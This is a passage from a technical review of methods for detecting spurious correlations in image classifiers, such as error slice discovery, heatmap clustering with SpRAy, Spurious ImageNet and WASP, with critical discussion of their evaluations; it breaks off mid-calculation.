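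For correlation slices, a much simpler method beat *Domino* on everyday photographs. It groups images by true label and predicted label, without using their visual content, and returns each group as a slice. Kumar's test accuracies show why this works. On a balanced test set, 99% of the landbirds misclassified as waterbirds were on water, and 87% of the waterbirds misclassified as landbirds were on land. Ten images drawn at random from either set of errors would therefore nearly all belong to the corresponding minority group. This makes high scores on Waterbirds weak evidence for a more sophisticated method, although the simple method can't describe its slices.

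Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried the classifier's activations in place of CLIP embeddings. This lowered precision by nearly 15 points across the everyday photographs, but the difference was much smaller for correlation slices. A classifier that uses a cue has to represent it somewhere, so its activations are a reasonable place to look for the cue.

### Strengthening the cue before clustering

Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, take that idea further by training a second network that relies on the cue as much as possible. They do this with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The network minimises

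$$\text{average loss} + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $W$ is the list of its weights. A large $\lambda$ leaves the network too little capacity to memorise exceptions, so it settles for a simple rule, and the simplest rule available is often the cue.

To choose $\lambda$ without group labels, they train networks with several values and look at the probability each gives to the correct label. If a network relies on the background, this probability should be high for waterbirds on water and low for waterbirds on land. They therefore pick the value for which the probability varies most within each class.

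FACTS then fits a separate mixture model for each class, using CLIP embeddings and the biased network's full output scores. *Domino* uses only the predicted class instead of the scores. The scores contain more information because they can distinguish a waterbird that is clearly classified correctly from one that only just gets the right label.

The harder tests used NICO++, a collection of photographs of six kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water or dim light. Yenamandra and colleagues selected the training images so that 95% of those in each context showed one class. This gave each class five minority contexts, or 30 slices in total. They measured precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the group in question. FACTS scored 0.62 and *Domino* 0.27. For the bird class, which usually appeared on grass, FACTS returned separate slices of birds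 on water (21% accuracy), birds at sunset (22%) and birds on grass (100%).

Most of the gain came from the biased network's scores. Precision-at-10 was 0.58 without the CLIP embeddings and 0.38 with the embeddings alone. But precision-at-10 matches each true group with the best of all the slices returned, so it doesn't penalise a method for returning many useless ones, and FACTS fits 36 slices per class. This is less of a concern because when Yenamandra and colleagues sorted the slices by accuracy in a separate test, nearly all the minority slices came out at the top.

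Amplification also exposes the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups on training images. A standard network had memorised the exceptions, so its training accuracy on the two groups differed by only 0.001. With the amplified network, the difference was 0.23. However, the engineer doesn't plan to use the amplified network, so this test can show that the data contain an easy cue, but not how much her own classifier relies on it.

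### Finding several subgroups at once

A class can have more than one weak subgroup, and a method that only separates right predictions from wrong ones will mix these subgroups together. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents DIM, a decomposition method that searches for the subgroups one after another.

For each image in a class, DIM takes the CLIP embedding $x$ and a short list $z$ of facts about how the classifier handled it, such as its loss and whether the prediction was right. It searches for a direction $w$ among the embeddings and a direction $h$ among the facts that vary together as strongly as possible:

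$$\max_{w,h}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(w \cdot x)(h \cdot z)\bigr]$$

It then subtracts from $x$ and $z$ what these two directions account for and repeats the search on the remainder. Each round gives a new direction, which should correspond to another subgroup. DIM assigns every validation image to the direction on which it scores highest, calculates the accuracy on each resulting set and reports the lowest.

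Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 20 broad classes each contain five narrower ones. Their network classified 54.6% of aquatic mammals correctly, but only 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. DIM identified 57.5% of the weak subgroups, compared with 45.0% for an earlier method that finds a single direction per class and 35.0% for *Domino*.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The test was to find the two worst of five subgroups, so picking two at random would find 40% of them on average. A version of DIM that ignored the classifier and looked only for the directions along which the embeddings vary most found 52.5%. There were 40 weak subgroups in all, so the difference between 52.5% and 57.5% is two subgroups.

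Beavers and whales aren't spurious cues either. DIM comes closest to finding such cues on Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs with strong spurious correlations, where it linked the class "balance beam" to children playing and to uneven bars. There were no known subgroups to score these results against. To produce the descriptions, a language model summarises captions of similar images from a huge web collection, but those images needn't resemble the ones the classifier got wrong.

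### Language models that propose attributes

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed et al., 2024) uses a language model to suggest what the errors have in common, then checks each suggestion against the images. It first maps the classifier's internal features into a space shared by images and text. Within a class, it subtracts the average for wrongly classified images from the average for correctly classified ones. It then retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences from captions or radiology reports that best match the difference. For collapsed lungs, many of those sentences mention chest tubes.

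A language model receives the sentences but no images, and lists attributes that the classifier may depend on. It writes several test sentences for each attribute. LADDER scores every image by its similarity to those test sentences and collects the images with low scores, which should lack the attribute. If their error rate is at least 10% higher than that of the whole class, they count as an error slice.

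Defining slices by what is missing suits the chest X-ray problem, since the dangerous errors occur in patients *without* a drain. LADDER can also use information from outside the image. It used the records attached to mammograms to find a 19.5-point accuracy gap between patients over 70 and the rest.

Ghosh and colleagues report that their classifier recognised about 98% of pneumothorax cases with chest tubes and 31% of those without. Elsewhere they report that the standard classifier was 60.3% accurate on pneumothorax patients without tubes. The 31% and 60.3% figures may come from different sets of images, but the method could also exaggerate the gap between cases with and without tubes. It selects sentences that match correctly classified images, then uses the same internal features to form the slice from images that match those sentences poorly. Misclassified images will therefore tend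 to end up in the slice even if the sentences describe tubes badly. Checking a sample of the slice for tubes by eye would show how much this matters.

An attribute can pass without being a cue. On Waterbirds, LADDER found that accuracy was 97.3% for flying waterbirds and 68.6% for other waterbirds. The classifier might use flying as a cue, or flying might be correlated with images that look like open water.

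Gannamaneni and colleagues avoid open-ended suggestions. A safety expert fixes the attributes in advance, CLIP labels each image for them, and an exhaustive search looks for weak combinations, such as women wearing hats. CLIP makes mistakes, which usually bring the error rates of the two sets closer together. Suppose that CLIP is right for a share $a$ of the images it labels "hat" and a share $b$ of those it labels "no hat". If the classifier's error rates on the two sets are $e_1$ and $e_0$, the true error rate for images with hats is

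$$\frac{b\,e_1 - (1-a)\,e_0}{a + b - 1}$$

For example, with $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.95$ and observed error rates of 40% and 5%, the true rate is 65%. This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to CLIP's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that they were sometimes related. They estimated CLIP's precision by checking 60 images per attribute.

They tested the method on a network that was meant to label celebrity portraits "person" but often labelled them "artifact" when the person wore a hat. For women with hats, the observed error rate was 38%, the corrected rate 61% and the true rate 69%. For people with hats and no beard, the correction raised the rate too far, from 33% to 69%, when the true rate was 51%. In the same test, *Domino*'s top slice contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, which is too broad to act on. Because the attributes are fixed, the search can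 only find weaknesses along dimensions that the expert thought of.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) criticises methods such as *Domino* for a different reason. They explain errors with auxiliary models unconnected to the classifier, so CLIP may call a slice "forest" although the classifier responds to the colour green. *CB-SLICE* looks for slices in concept-bottleneck models. These networks first predict a set of recognisable concepts and then calculate the class from those, so the explanation uses the same concepts as the prediction. However, the method only works on classifiers built this way.

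### Testing a hypothesis by its trend

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for object detection, where a network has to locate every object in an image. Its unit of analysis is therefore a single object rather than a whole image. A detector can find one bicycle in a photograph and miss another behind a pedestrian, and an error rate per image would not separate the two results.

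A language model proposes hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", partly from general knowledge and partly from descriptions of the data. For each object, a vision-language model then answers whether the hypothesis applies. GH-ESD uses the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" to calculate a degree of match between 0 and 1:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

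If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as $c$ rises. GH-ESD sorts the objects with $c$ above 0.5, moves a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. In one comparison, "dumpsters that look like trucks" passed and "very distant cars" failed, while "cars hidden by trees" had too few examples to judge.

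This test looks too easy to pass, because the steepest of many noisy slopes will often be positive by chance, especially in small windows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance threshold and a correction for testing many hypotheses. Its combined score for precision and recall was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope test, which suggests that the slope test's weakness did little harm here.

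For their main evaluation, the researchers built a benchmark of 42 slices, half for detection and half for outlining objects, which took annotators 1,500 hours. GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73 on the detection slices, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, a method that combines simple tags. GH-ESD also needed only 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 needed 3,666 combinations of tags. General knowledge contributed most to GH-ESD's precision, since hypotheses from that source alone scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those from the data alone. However, the benchmark is easier than real use because the researchers replaced the detectors' predictions with correct answers for every object outside the 42 slices, which removed all other errors.

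Many of these slices are unrelated to spurious correlations. For example, a bicycle behind a person is hard to detect because part of it is hidden. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore also applied the method to image classifiers with known cues, and compared its precision-at-10 with that of other methods. ViG-FACTS in the table is a visually grounded version of FACTS.

| Test | *Domino* | FACTS | LADDER | ViG-FACTS | GH-ESD |
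|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blond hair | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NICO++, 75% correlation | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| NICO++, 90% correlation | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| NICO++, 95% correlation | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Only NICO++ separates the better methods, and GH-ESD and ViG-FACTS score close together on it even though one tests hypotheses in words and the other clusters images. LADDER does worse than FACTS in every row, but Ghosh and colleagues reported that LADDER outperformed FACTS in all their experiments. Both teams were comparing their own method with other people's, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than either.

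### Do people draw the right conclusion?

A slice is useful only if someone can work out from it where the classifier fails. Johnson and colleagues argue that automatic evaluations don't measure this. Some check a slice's size and error rate but not its coherence. Others replace the human judge with a language model, which can produce nonsense. The most common kind checks whether a method recovers groups already known to be weak, but nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's weaknesses, so a method may get no credit for finding a real weakness that isn't on the list.

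Plumb, who led the study of tennis rackets and people, also led the 2023 study that introduced PlaneSpot, a method for what it called blindspot discovery. Like Eyuboglu and colleagues, that study evaluated methods using known groups. In a second set of tests, Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated classifiers whose other errors were random, so that the known slice was the only one to find. *Domino* often scored higher in these tests than with real classifiers. Johnson and colleagues' study, which Plumb co-wrote, tests the missing step with people.

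They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five classes, among them giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each class they took four slices from *Domino*, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of errors, 60 in all. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of these, without knowing which method produced them. For every slice, the student looked at 20 images, wrote a description of where the network fails and marked the images that fitted it. Three students described each slice, giving 180 descriptions.

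To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find candidate images and then selected up to 40 that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a sample of the whole class. They found enough images (at least 15) for 136 of the descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
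|---|---|---|
| *Domino* | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Both methods gave significantly more images that fit the description than random errors did, but only *Domino* gave significantly more correct descriptions. The images used to check the descriptions came from the collection that the methods had searched, so some may have been in the slice itself, which would make the descriptions look better than they are. The result is still good evidence that *Domino* helps, because the check was the same for all three sources, but about a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were wrong.

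The students couldn't rely on coherence to spot incorrect descriptions, because the number of images that fitted a description was almost unrelated to whether it was correct (correlation 0.06). Among the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of *Domino* and PlaneSpot slices.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the methods select for errors. Suppose a collection has 500 photographs of giraffes behind fences and the network gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate no higher than for other giraffes. A method that favours errors could fill a slice with 20 of those 50. Every image in the slice would show a fence and every prediction would be wrong, even though fences made no difference to the error rate. The remedy is to look up other photographs of giraffes behind fences, including those that the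 network got right.

People also described the same slice differently. The three students all agreed on a description for only 25% of the *Domino* and PlaneSpot slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. A single slice can therefore have several plausible descriptions, and each one needs its own check.

### When there are no errors to group

All of these methods depend on the evaluation images containing exceptions to the cue. Suppose an engineer has a classifier with Kumar's test accuracies and a set of 1,199 images, the size of the Waterbirds validation set. The waterbirds that it would miss are, on average:

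| Mix of images | Missed on land | Missed on water | Share on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with 133 waterbirds on each background | 57 | 9 | 87% |
| Same as the training set, with 14 on land and 264 on water | 6 | 17 | 26% |

With the balanced set, the errors alone suggest that the background is the cause. With the training mix, most missed waterbirds are on water, and the six on land could easily go unnoticed in a larger cluster. She would need about 2,000 images in that mix to expect even ten missed waterbirds on land. If every waterbird in her collection were on water, she would find none, however many images she had.

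The newer methods share this limitation. FACTS can make a network fail on exceptions that a standard one has memorised, but it can't group exceptions that are missing from the data. A language model could propose "waterbirds on land" from general knowledge, but without examples the hypothesis would remain untested, like the one about cars hidden by trees. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage of the evaluation data limits what error slice discovery can find.

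Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like *Domino* could give people a false sense of security, and recommend that engineers also test on accurately labelled, representative images. To reveal a spurious correlation, the test set has to include the patients the classifier is meant to help. Engineers may have to collect those images deliberately, because a random sample of a hospital's archive will have about as small a proportion of untreated collapsed lungs as the archive itself. Without such images, engineers can still group the ones they have by what drove the predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

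## Finding shared cues in explanations and internal features

A classifier can label every horse in a collection correctly while recognising some by the horse itself and others by something else in the photograph. Examining errors can't reveal this difference, because there are none, but it may appear in the heatmaps and in the activity of the network's internal features.

### The watermark on the horses

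In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes that was a standard benchmark for years. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. For birds, the network's average precision (a score for ranking images of a class above all others) was 81%, against 46% for the Fisher vector classifier. For horses, the network scored 82% and the Fisher vector classifier 80%.

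For horse images, the network's heatmaps mostly highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's mostly highlighted the bottom left corner. Some photographs had a small copyright tag there from an online collection of horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse images had the tag, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier predicted "horse". These edits are the strongest evidence, because Clark and colleagues later found that heatmaps can highlight a watermark that a network never learned to link with a class.

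### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

People first found the tag by examining heatmaps one at a time, which is impractical for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps before people inspect them. It takes one heatmap per image of a class and shrinks each to a coarse grid, in their case 20 by 20 cells. It then builds a graph with each image as a point. Two images are linked, $w_{ij}=1$, if either heatmap is among the $k$ most similar to the other, and otherwise $w_{ij}=0$. They set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of images, or about six for a class of 300.

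The next step uses the graph's Laplacian, $L = D - W$. Here $W$ is the table of links, and $D$ has each image's number of links on its diagonal. For any list $u$ that assigns one number to each image,

$$u^\top L\, u = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)^2$$

This sum is small when linked images have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are the vectors of fixed norm that minimize the sum, each orthogonal to the ones before. If the graph has two unconnected parts, assigning 1 to every image in one part and 0 to every image in the other makes the sum zero, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of unconnected parts.

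Real clusters usually have a few links between them. If six heatmaps form two separate triangles of three linked heatmaps each, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the triangles changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one eigenvalue is now zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, called an eigengap, still indicates two clusters. The second eigenvector is positive on one triangle and negative on the other.

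SpRAy uses the first few eigenvectors as coordinates for the images and applies an ordinary clustering method to them. A person then looks at the images and heatmaps in each cluster to decide what they have in common. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a step that turns the coordinates into a two-dimensional map, where a person can look for small clusters.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy produced four clusters of horse images. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one cluster, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. The other two showed the copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs. The tag probably formed two clusters because its position on the grid depends on the shape of the photograph. The raw images and the network's heatmaps each formed a single main group, so the split came from how the Fisher vector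 classifier treated the images rather than how they looked.

An engineer can also use the eigenvalues to decide which classes to inspect first. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 classes by their second eigenvalue for the Fisher vector classifier. "Horse" came first and "boat" second, with a noticeable gap before the third class. The boat heatmaps highlighted the water below the boats, and the boats themselves counted as evidence against the class.

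### A cue that the engineers had added

Researchers already knew about the horse tag when SpRAy found it. The aeroplane cue was a harder test because nobody had noticed it, even though researchers had looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes. SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane images whose heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges.

The engineers had caused this by padding each photograph to the square shape the network needed, repeating the pixels at its border. For an aeroplane in the sky, this produces plain blue strips. To test whether the strips mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding. Random noise at the edges lowered the aeroplane score most, while sky-blue padding lowered it much less. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain padding of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, more at the top and bottom than at the sides.

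The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane. A separate cluster therefore shows that some predictions share a feature, but not that the feature determines them.

Heatmaps can suggest that two classifiers use different cues even when their accuracies suggest a shared one. Both the Fisher vector classifier and the network recognised more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse, which was usually in mid-jump and facing the camera, so the pose may explain why the network did better on these photographs. This explanation depends on the heatmaps being right, and editing out the hurdles would test more directly whether the network used them.

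### Comparing images and comparing features

Pixel heatmaps resemble each other only if the cue appears in roughly the same place. A ruler at the top of a skin photograph and a ruler at the bottom may produce heatmaps that don't overlap. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes how to avoid this problem by comparing the relevance of internal features, which layer-wise relevance propagation also computes on its way back to the pixels. If a feature responds to ruler markings anywhere in the image, and the analysis keeps only its highest relevance over all positions, the two photographs look similar despite the rulers' different positions.

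The result is a table with $n$ rows, one per image, and $m$ columns, one per feature. Here is an invented example with four of each:

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lesion only | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, lesion only | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, lesion and ruler | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| D, lesion and ruler | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Comparing every pair of rows gives an $n \times n$ matrix of distances between images. A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.98, C and D have a similarity of 0.97, and all other pairs are below 0.33. This identifies sets of images to look at, such as C and D. Comparing columns gives an $m \times m$ matrix of distances between features. Features 3 and 4 have a similarity of 0.98 because the network uses them on the same images. This identifies a part of the network to investigate, but someone has to look at the images that activate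 those features most to find out that the features respond to rulers.

Pahde and colleagues tried both approaches on three collections of medical images and one of heart recordings. Some cues were already in the data. In ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs, rulers tend to appear beside malignant lesions and plasters beside benign ones. The team also planted a cue in one class of each collection:

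- a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, around melanomas
- a timestamp on endoscopy images that showed disease
- extra brightness in chest X-rays with an enlarged heart
- static noise in heart recordings with a thickened heart muscle

They then examined a network's predictions for the melanoma images. They used only one class because images from several classes might simply cluster by class.

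| What they compared | Cues in the clusters they highlighted |
|---|---|
| Images, by pixel heatmap | black circle |
| Images, by internal relevance | black circle, ruler |
| Features, by what activates them | ruler, white hair |
| Features, by internal relevance | ruler, bluish tint |

The black circle is always at the edge of the image, so images containing it formed a cluster even when compared by pixel heatmap. Images with rulers formed a cluster when compared by internal relevance but were scattered when compared by pixel heatmap. Extra brightness, which has no location, was hard to make out on the map of features but easy to find by comparing images. A cluster of images also provides examples of the cue, and Pahde and colleagues used such examples to retrieve similar images.

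### When the cue is the usual strategy

Many of these searches look for outliers, on the assumption that a classifier treats images with the cue differently from most others. That assumption fails when the cue is dominant. Pahde and colleagues planted the timestamp and the noise in the heart recordings as strong cues, but neither stood out clearly as an outlier in their experiments.

We would expect this from how the method works. If a network recognises most diseased images by their timestamp, those images form the main cluster, and the unusual images are the ones it recognises by the disease. In a collection where every waterbird is on water, a classifier that uses only the water could produce similar heatmaps for all of them. The graph would then have one cluster and no eigengap.

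One remedy is to examine the large clusters as well as the small ones. Pahde and colleagues did this with PCX, which fits a mixture model to the internal relevances and treats the centre of each cluster as a typical way of reaching the prediction. They report that they detected all the cues they considered, though no single method was best for every cue. But they knew which cues to expect. Someone who didn't know about the timestamp might notice only the disease in a large cluster of diseased images.

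The balance between clusters matters too. Delzer and Bender coloured half of the images of the digit zero red and left all other digits white. SpRAy cleanly separated the zeros that the classifier recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. This case was easy because the cue was obvious and the two groups were equal in size. In their other experiments, SpRAy worked less well with more complex features and with very small minority groups.

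### The principal components of a class

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that are enough on their own to make a classifier predict a class. They call a spurious feature *harmful* if it makes the classifier predict a class that is not in the image, such as "hummingbird" for a bird feeder with no hummingbird.

Their search starts in the last layer, where the score of class $k$ is a weighted sum of internal features. For image $x$, let $\psi_k(x)$ be the list of the features' activations, each multiplied by its weight for class $k$. The sum of this list, plus a constant, is the class score. Principal component analysis finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which these lists vary most among the training images of the class. The score then splits into one contribution per direction:

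$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = \Bigl(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Bigr)\, v_l \cdot \bigl(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\bigr)$$

where $\bar\psi_k$ is the average list for the class. For hummingbirds, one direction corresponds to a feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training images.

The network has 2,048 such directions per class, so Neuhaus and colleagues narrowed them down before anyone inspected them. For each of the first 128, they started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximize $\alpha_l$. They kept the ten directions whose generated images gave the highest confidence in the class. Generating images this way works only with a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, because with an ordinary network the images would look like noise.

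For each direction, a person then looked at the generated image, the five training images with the largest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps for all six. They marked the direction as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training images contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

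This works even if the training images contain no errors. However, because principal components describe variation, a cue that appeared with the same strength in every image of a class would be part of the average $\bar\psi_k$ and would not produce its own direction. The feeder is detectable partly because most hummingbird photographs do not include one.

### Testing with real photographs

To check the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues searched 9 million photographs for images that had a high $\alpha_l$ but did not show the class object. Four classifiers labelled graffiti as a freight car, eucalyptus leaves as a koala, and bees on a feeder as a hummingbird, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. These are ordinary photographs, so grey boxes or other edits can't have caused the errors.

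They turned 100 of the cues into a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 images for each cue. The score is an AUROC. For hummingbirds, it is the probability that a classifier gives a higher hummingbird score to a random hummingbird photograph than to a random photograph with only the feeder or a similar cue. The averages over all 100 cues include:

| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
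|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50, used for the search | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | larger ImageNet first | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | larger ImageNet first | 86.0% | 0.917 |

The larger version of ImageNet has classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training penalizes a network for confusing them with hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. Training on this version helped, but some classes remained badly affected by spurious correlations.

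The classifiers would probably score higher on a random sample of feeders, because Neuhaus and colleagues included an image only if at least two of four classifiers had predicted the absent class. One of the four was the robust ResNet50, which also ranked the candidate images, so its low score partly reflects how they chose the test set. Comparing the two ConvNeXt-L networks, or the two ViT-B networks, is more informative.

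### Reading cues from the weights

*WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) looks for cues in the weights of the final layer. It uses a network that represents images and text in the same space, such as CLIP. The weights for each class start as the embedding of the class name, such as "fire truck". Training on labelled images then shifts them towards whatever else helps to identify the class, which for fire trucks may include firefighters.

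To see where the weights have ended up, WASP collects candidate phrases from automatic captions of the training images. A language model and a dictionary remove those that describe a class. For each remaining phrase $c$ with embedding $e(c)$, the score for class $k$ is

$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot e(c) - \min_{k'} \, w_{k'} \cdot e(c)$$

where $w_k$ are the trained weights. A phrase scores highly if it is much closer to this class than to the class it fits least. For Waterbirds, WASP returned "forest", "bamboo" and "log" for landbirds, and "lake", "boat" and "swimming" for waterbirds.

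The formula uses only the weights after training. "Lake" may have been closer to "waterbird" than to "landbird" before training, so a high score doesn't prove that the classifier learned the link from the training images. Subtracting the same score computed with the starting weights would measure how much the link changed during training.

Păduraru and colleagues argue that counting cues in a dataset can give false alarms, because a classifier may never learn a correlation that is harder to learn than the class itself. This seems right in principle, since a faint signature in the corner of an image might correlate with a class without affecting the classifier. Their blond hair example is less convincing. WASP found no cues for the blond class, which they consider correct because feminine features did not push the classifier towards either class. But it returned "man" for the non-blond class.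 With only two classes, evidence for non-blond is evidence against blond, so the classifier had learned something about gender.

Their experiment with no counterexamples provides stronger evidence. They removed all the minority images from the Waterbirds training data, and standard training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 43.2%. When they penalized the classifier for placing the phrases WASP had found closer to one class than another, accuracy rose to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% for random phrases. WASP had therefore identified relevant cues from data in which no image contradicted them. On the blond-hair data, though, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

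They also tested cues for ImageNet on generated pictures. A version of CLIP trained on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in all 1,000 pictures. When they added firefighters, it recognised the bird in only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% "fire truck", though no truck was present. The added people may shrink or partly hide the bird, which could explain some of the misses, but not why the classifier chose "fire truck" so consistently. Other networks were correct on between 4.6% and 81.5% of the same pictures.

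### Reliance and co-occurrence

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to separate the features that a vision transformer relies on from those that merely occur with a class. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate part of the transformer's calculations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable things, such as wheels or graffiti. The transcoder's weights show how strongly feature $s$ in one layer feeds into feature $t$ in a later one.

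A large weight can be misleading, because two features may have a strong connection on paper and almost never be active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by the share of images in which both are active:

$$\hat w_{s\to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \times w_{s\to t}$$

They tested this by replacing the ten most strongly connected features for a class with their average values. Across 50 ImageNet classes, this lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%. Accuracy fell only to 48% when they chose the ten features by the original weights, and to 50% when they chose them by how often they were active together. Replacing random features did not lower accuracy. The combined measure is thus better than either part alone at identifying features that matter.

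To find spurious cues, they first pick the feature with the most influence on a class and then sort the features that feed into it:

| | Often active on images of the class | Rarely active on images of the class |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong connection** | "causal", a feature that identifies the class | "spurious", a feature the model relies on although it rarely occurs |
| **Weak connection** | "non-discriminative", a feature that several classes may share | not used |

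The method identified graffiti as a spurious cue for freight cars and feeders as a spurious cue for hummingbirds, as Neuhaus and colleagues had found. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers two classes whose cues were already known. The "spurious" cell would also contain the misleading weights, since they too connect features that are rarely active together.

More importantly, rarity is a poor sign that a feature is spurious. Water appears behind 95% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, so if a classifier relied on water, the feature would have a strong connection to the class and co-occur with it often, and the rule would call it "causal". Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by counting co-occurrence on images from three datasets, hoping that the datasets have different biases. That could help with a copyright tag, but waterbirds are near water in most photographs, regardless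 of the source.

### Rare but valid, common but spurious

How often a classifier uses a strategy therefore doesn't show whether the strategy is legitimate. The Fisher vector classifier used water, a spurious cue, to recognize almost all boats. Conversely, Pahde and colleagues point out that unusual behaviour can be clinically valid, as when a network uses a real sign of disease that few patients have. They leave it to medical experts to decide whether the behaviour is valid.

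Some methods reduce this work, but they still require a decision about which cues are spurious. In WASP, a language model decides which phrases describe a class and which are potential cues. It left "swimming" on the list of potential cues for waterbirds, but whether that is a fair clue depends on whether the task allows the classifier to use behaviour. Neuhaus and colleagues relied on a machine-learning researcher, which is reasonable for feeders and freight cars. A second reviewer agreed with all but 15 of the 337 features that the first had marked, but didn't check any others, so any cue that the first had overlooked stayed out of the results.

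Interpreting cues in medical images takes more knowledge, and the conclusions are less certain. The bluish tint in the melanoma experiment might come from a particular camera or be the colour of the lesions. A dermatologist could look at the images in the cluster and judge which is more likely. To find out how much the tint affects the classifier's predictions, she would have to change it in the same photographs and compare the predictions before and after.

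## Testing a suspected cue and finding the images that carry it

An engineer may suspect a cue after seeing one image, such as a misclassified lesion with a bluish tint, or a pattern across many images, such as a cluster of heatmaps or an error slice. If she starts with one image, she needs others, with and without the cue, to test whether it affects the classifier's predictions in general. If she starts with a pattern, she has to find the images that carry the cue, and her collection probably has no labels for it.

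### What a sound test needs

Pahde and colleagues ran a very clean test on one of their planted cues. In training, 20% of the melanoma images had the black circle. One network was 87% accurate on unaltered test images. When the team added the circle to every test image, accuracy fell to 28%, and the share of other lesions that the network labelled melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. (This last change is close to what Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score measures.)

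The result is convincing because the suspicion did not come from the test images, each image kept its true class, and only the circle changed. The circle was also the only cue tested, so nobody had picked the most striking result out of many.

This last condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose an engineer tries 16 unrelated cues, none of which has any effect, on a classifier that recognises 90% of objects. For each cue, she compares 50 images that have it with 50 that don't. The standard error of each gap is

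$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} = 0.06$$

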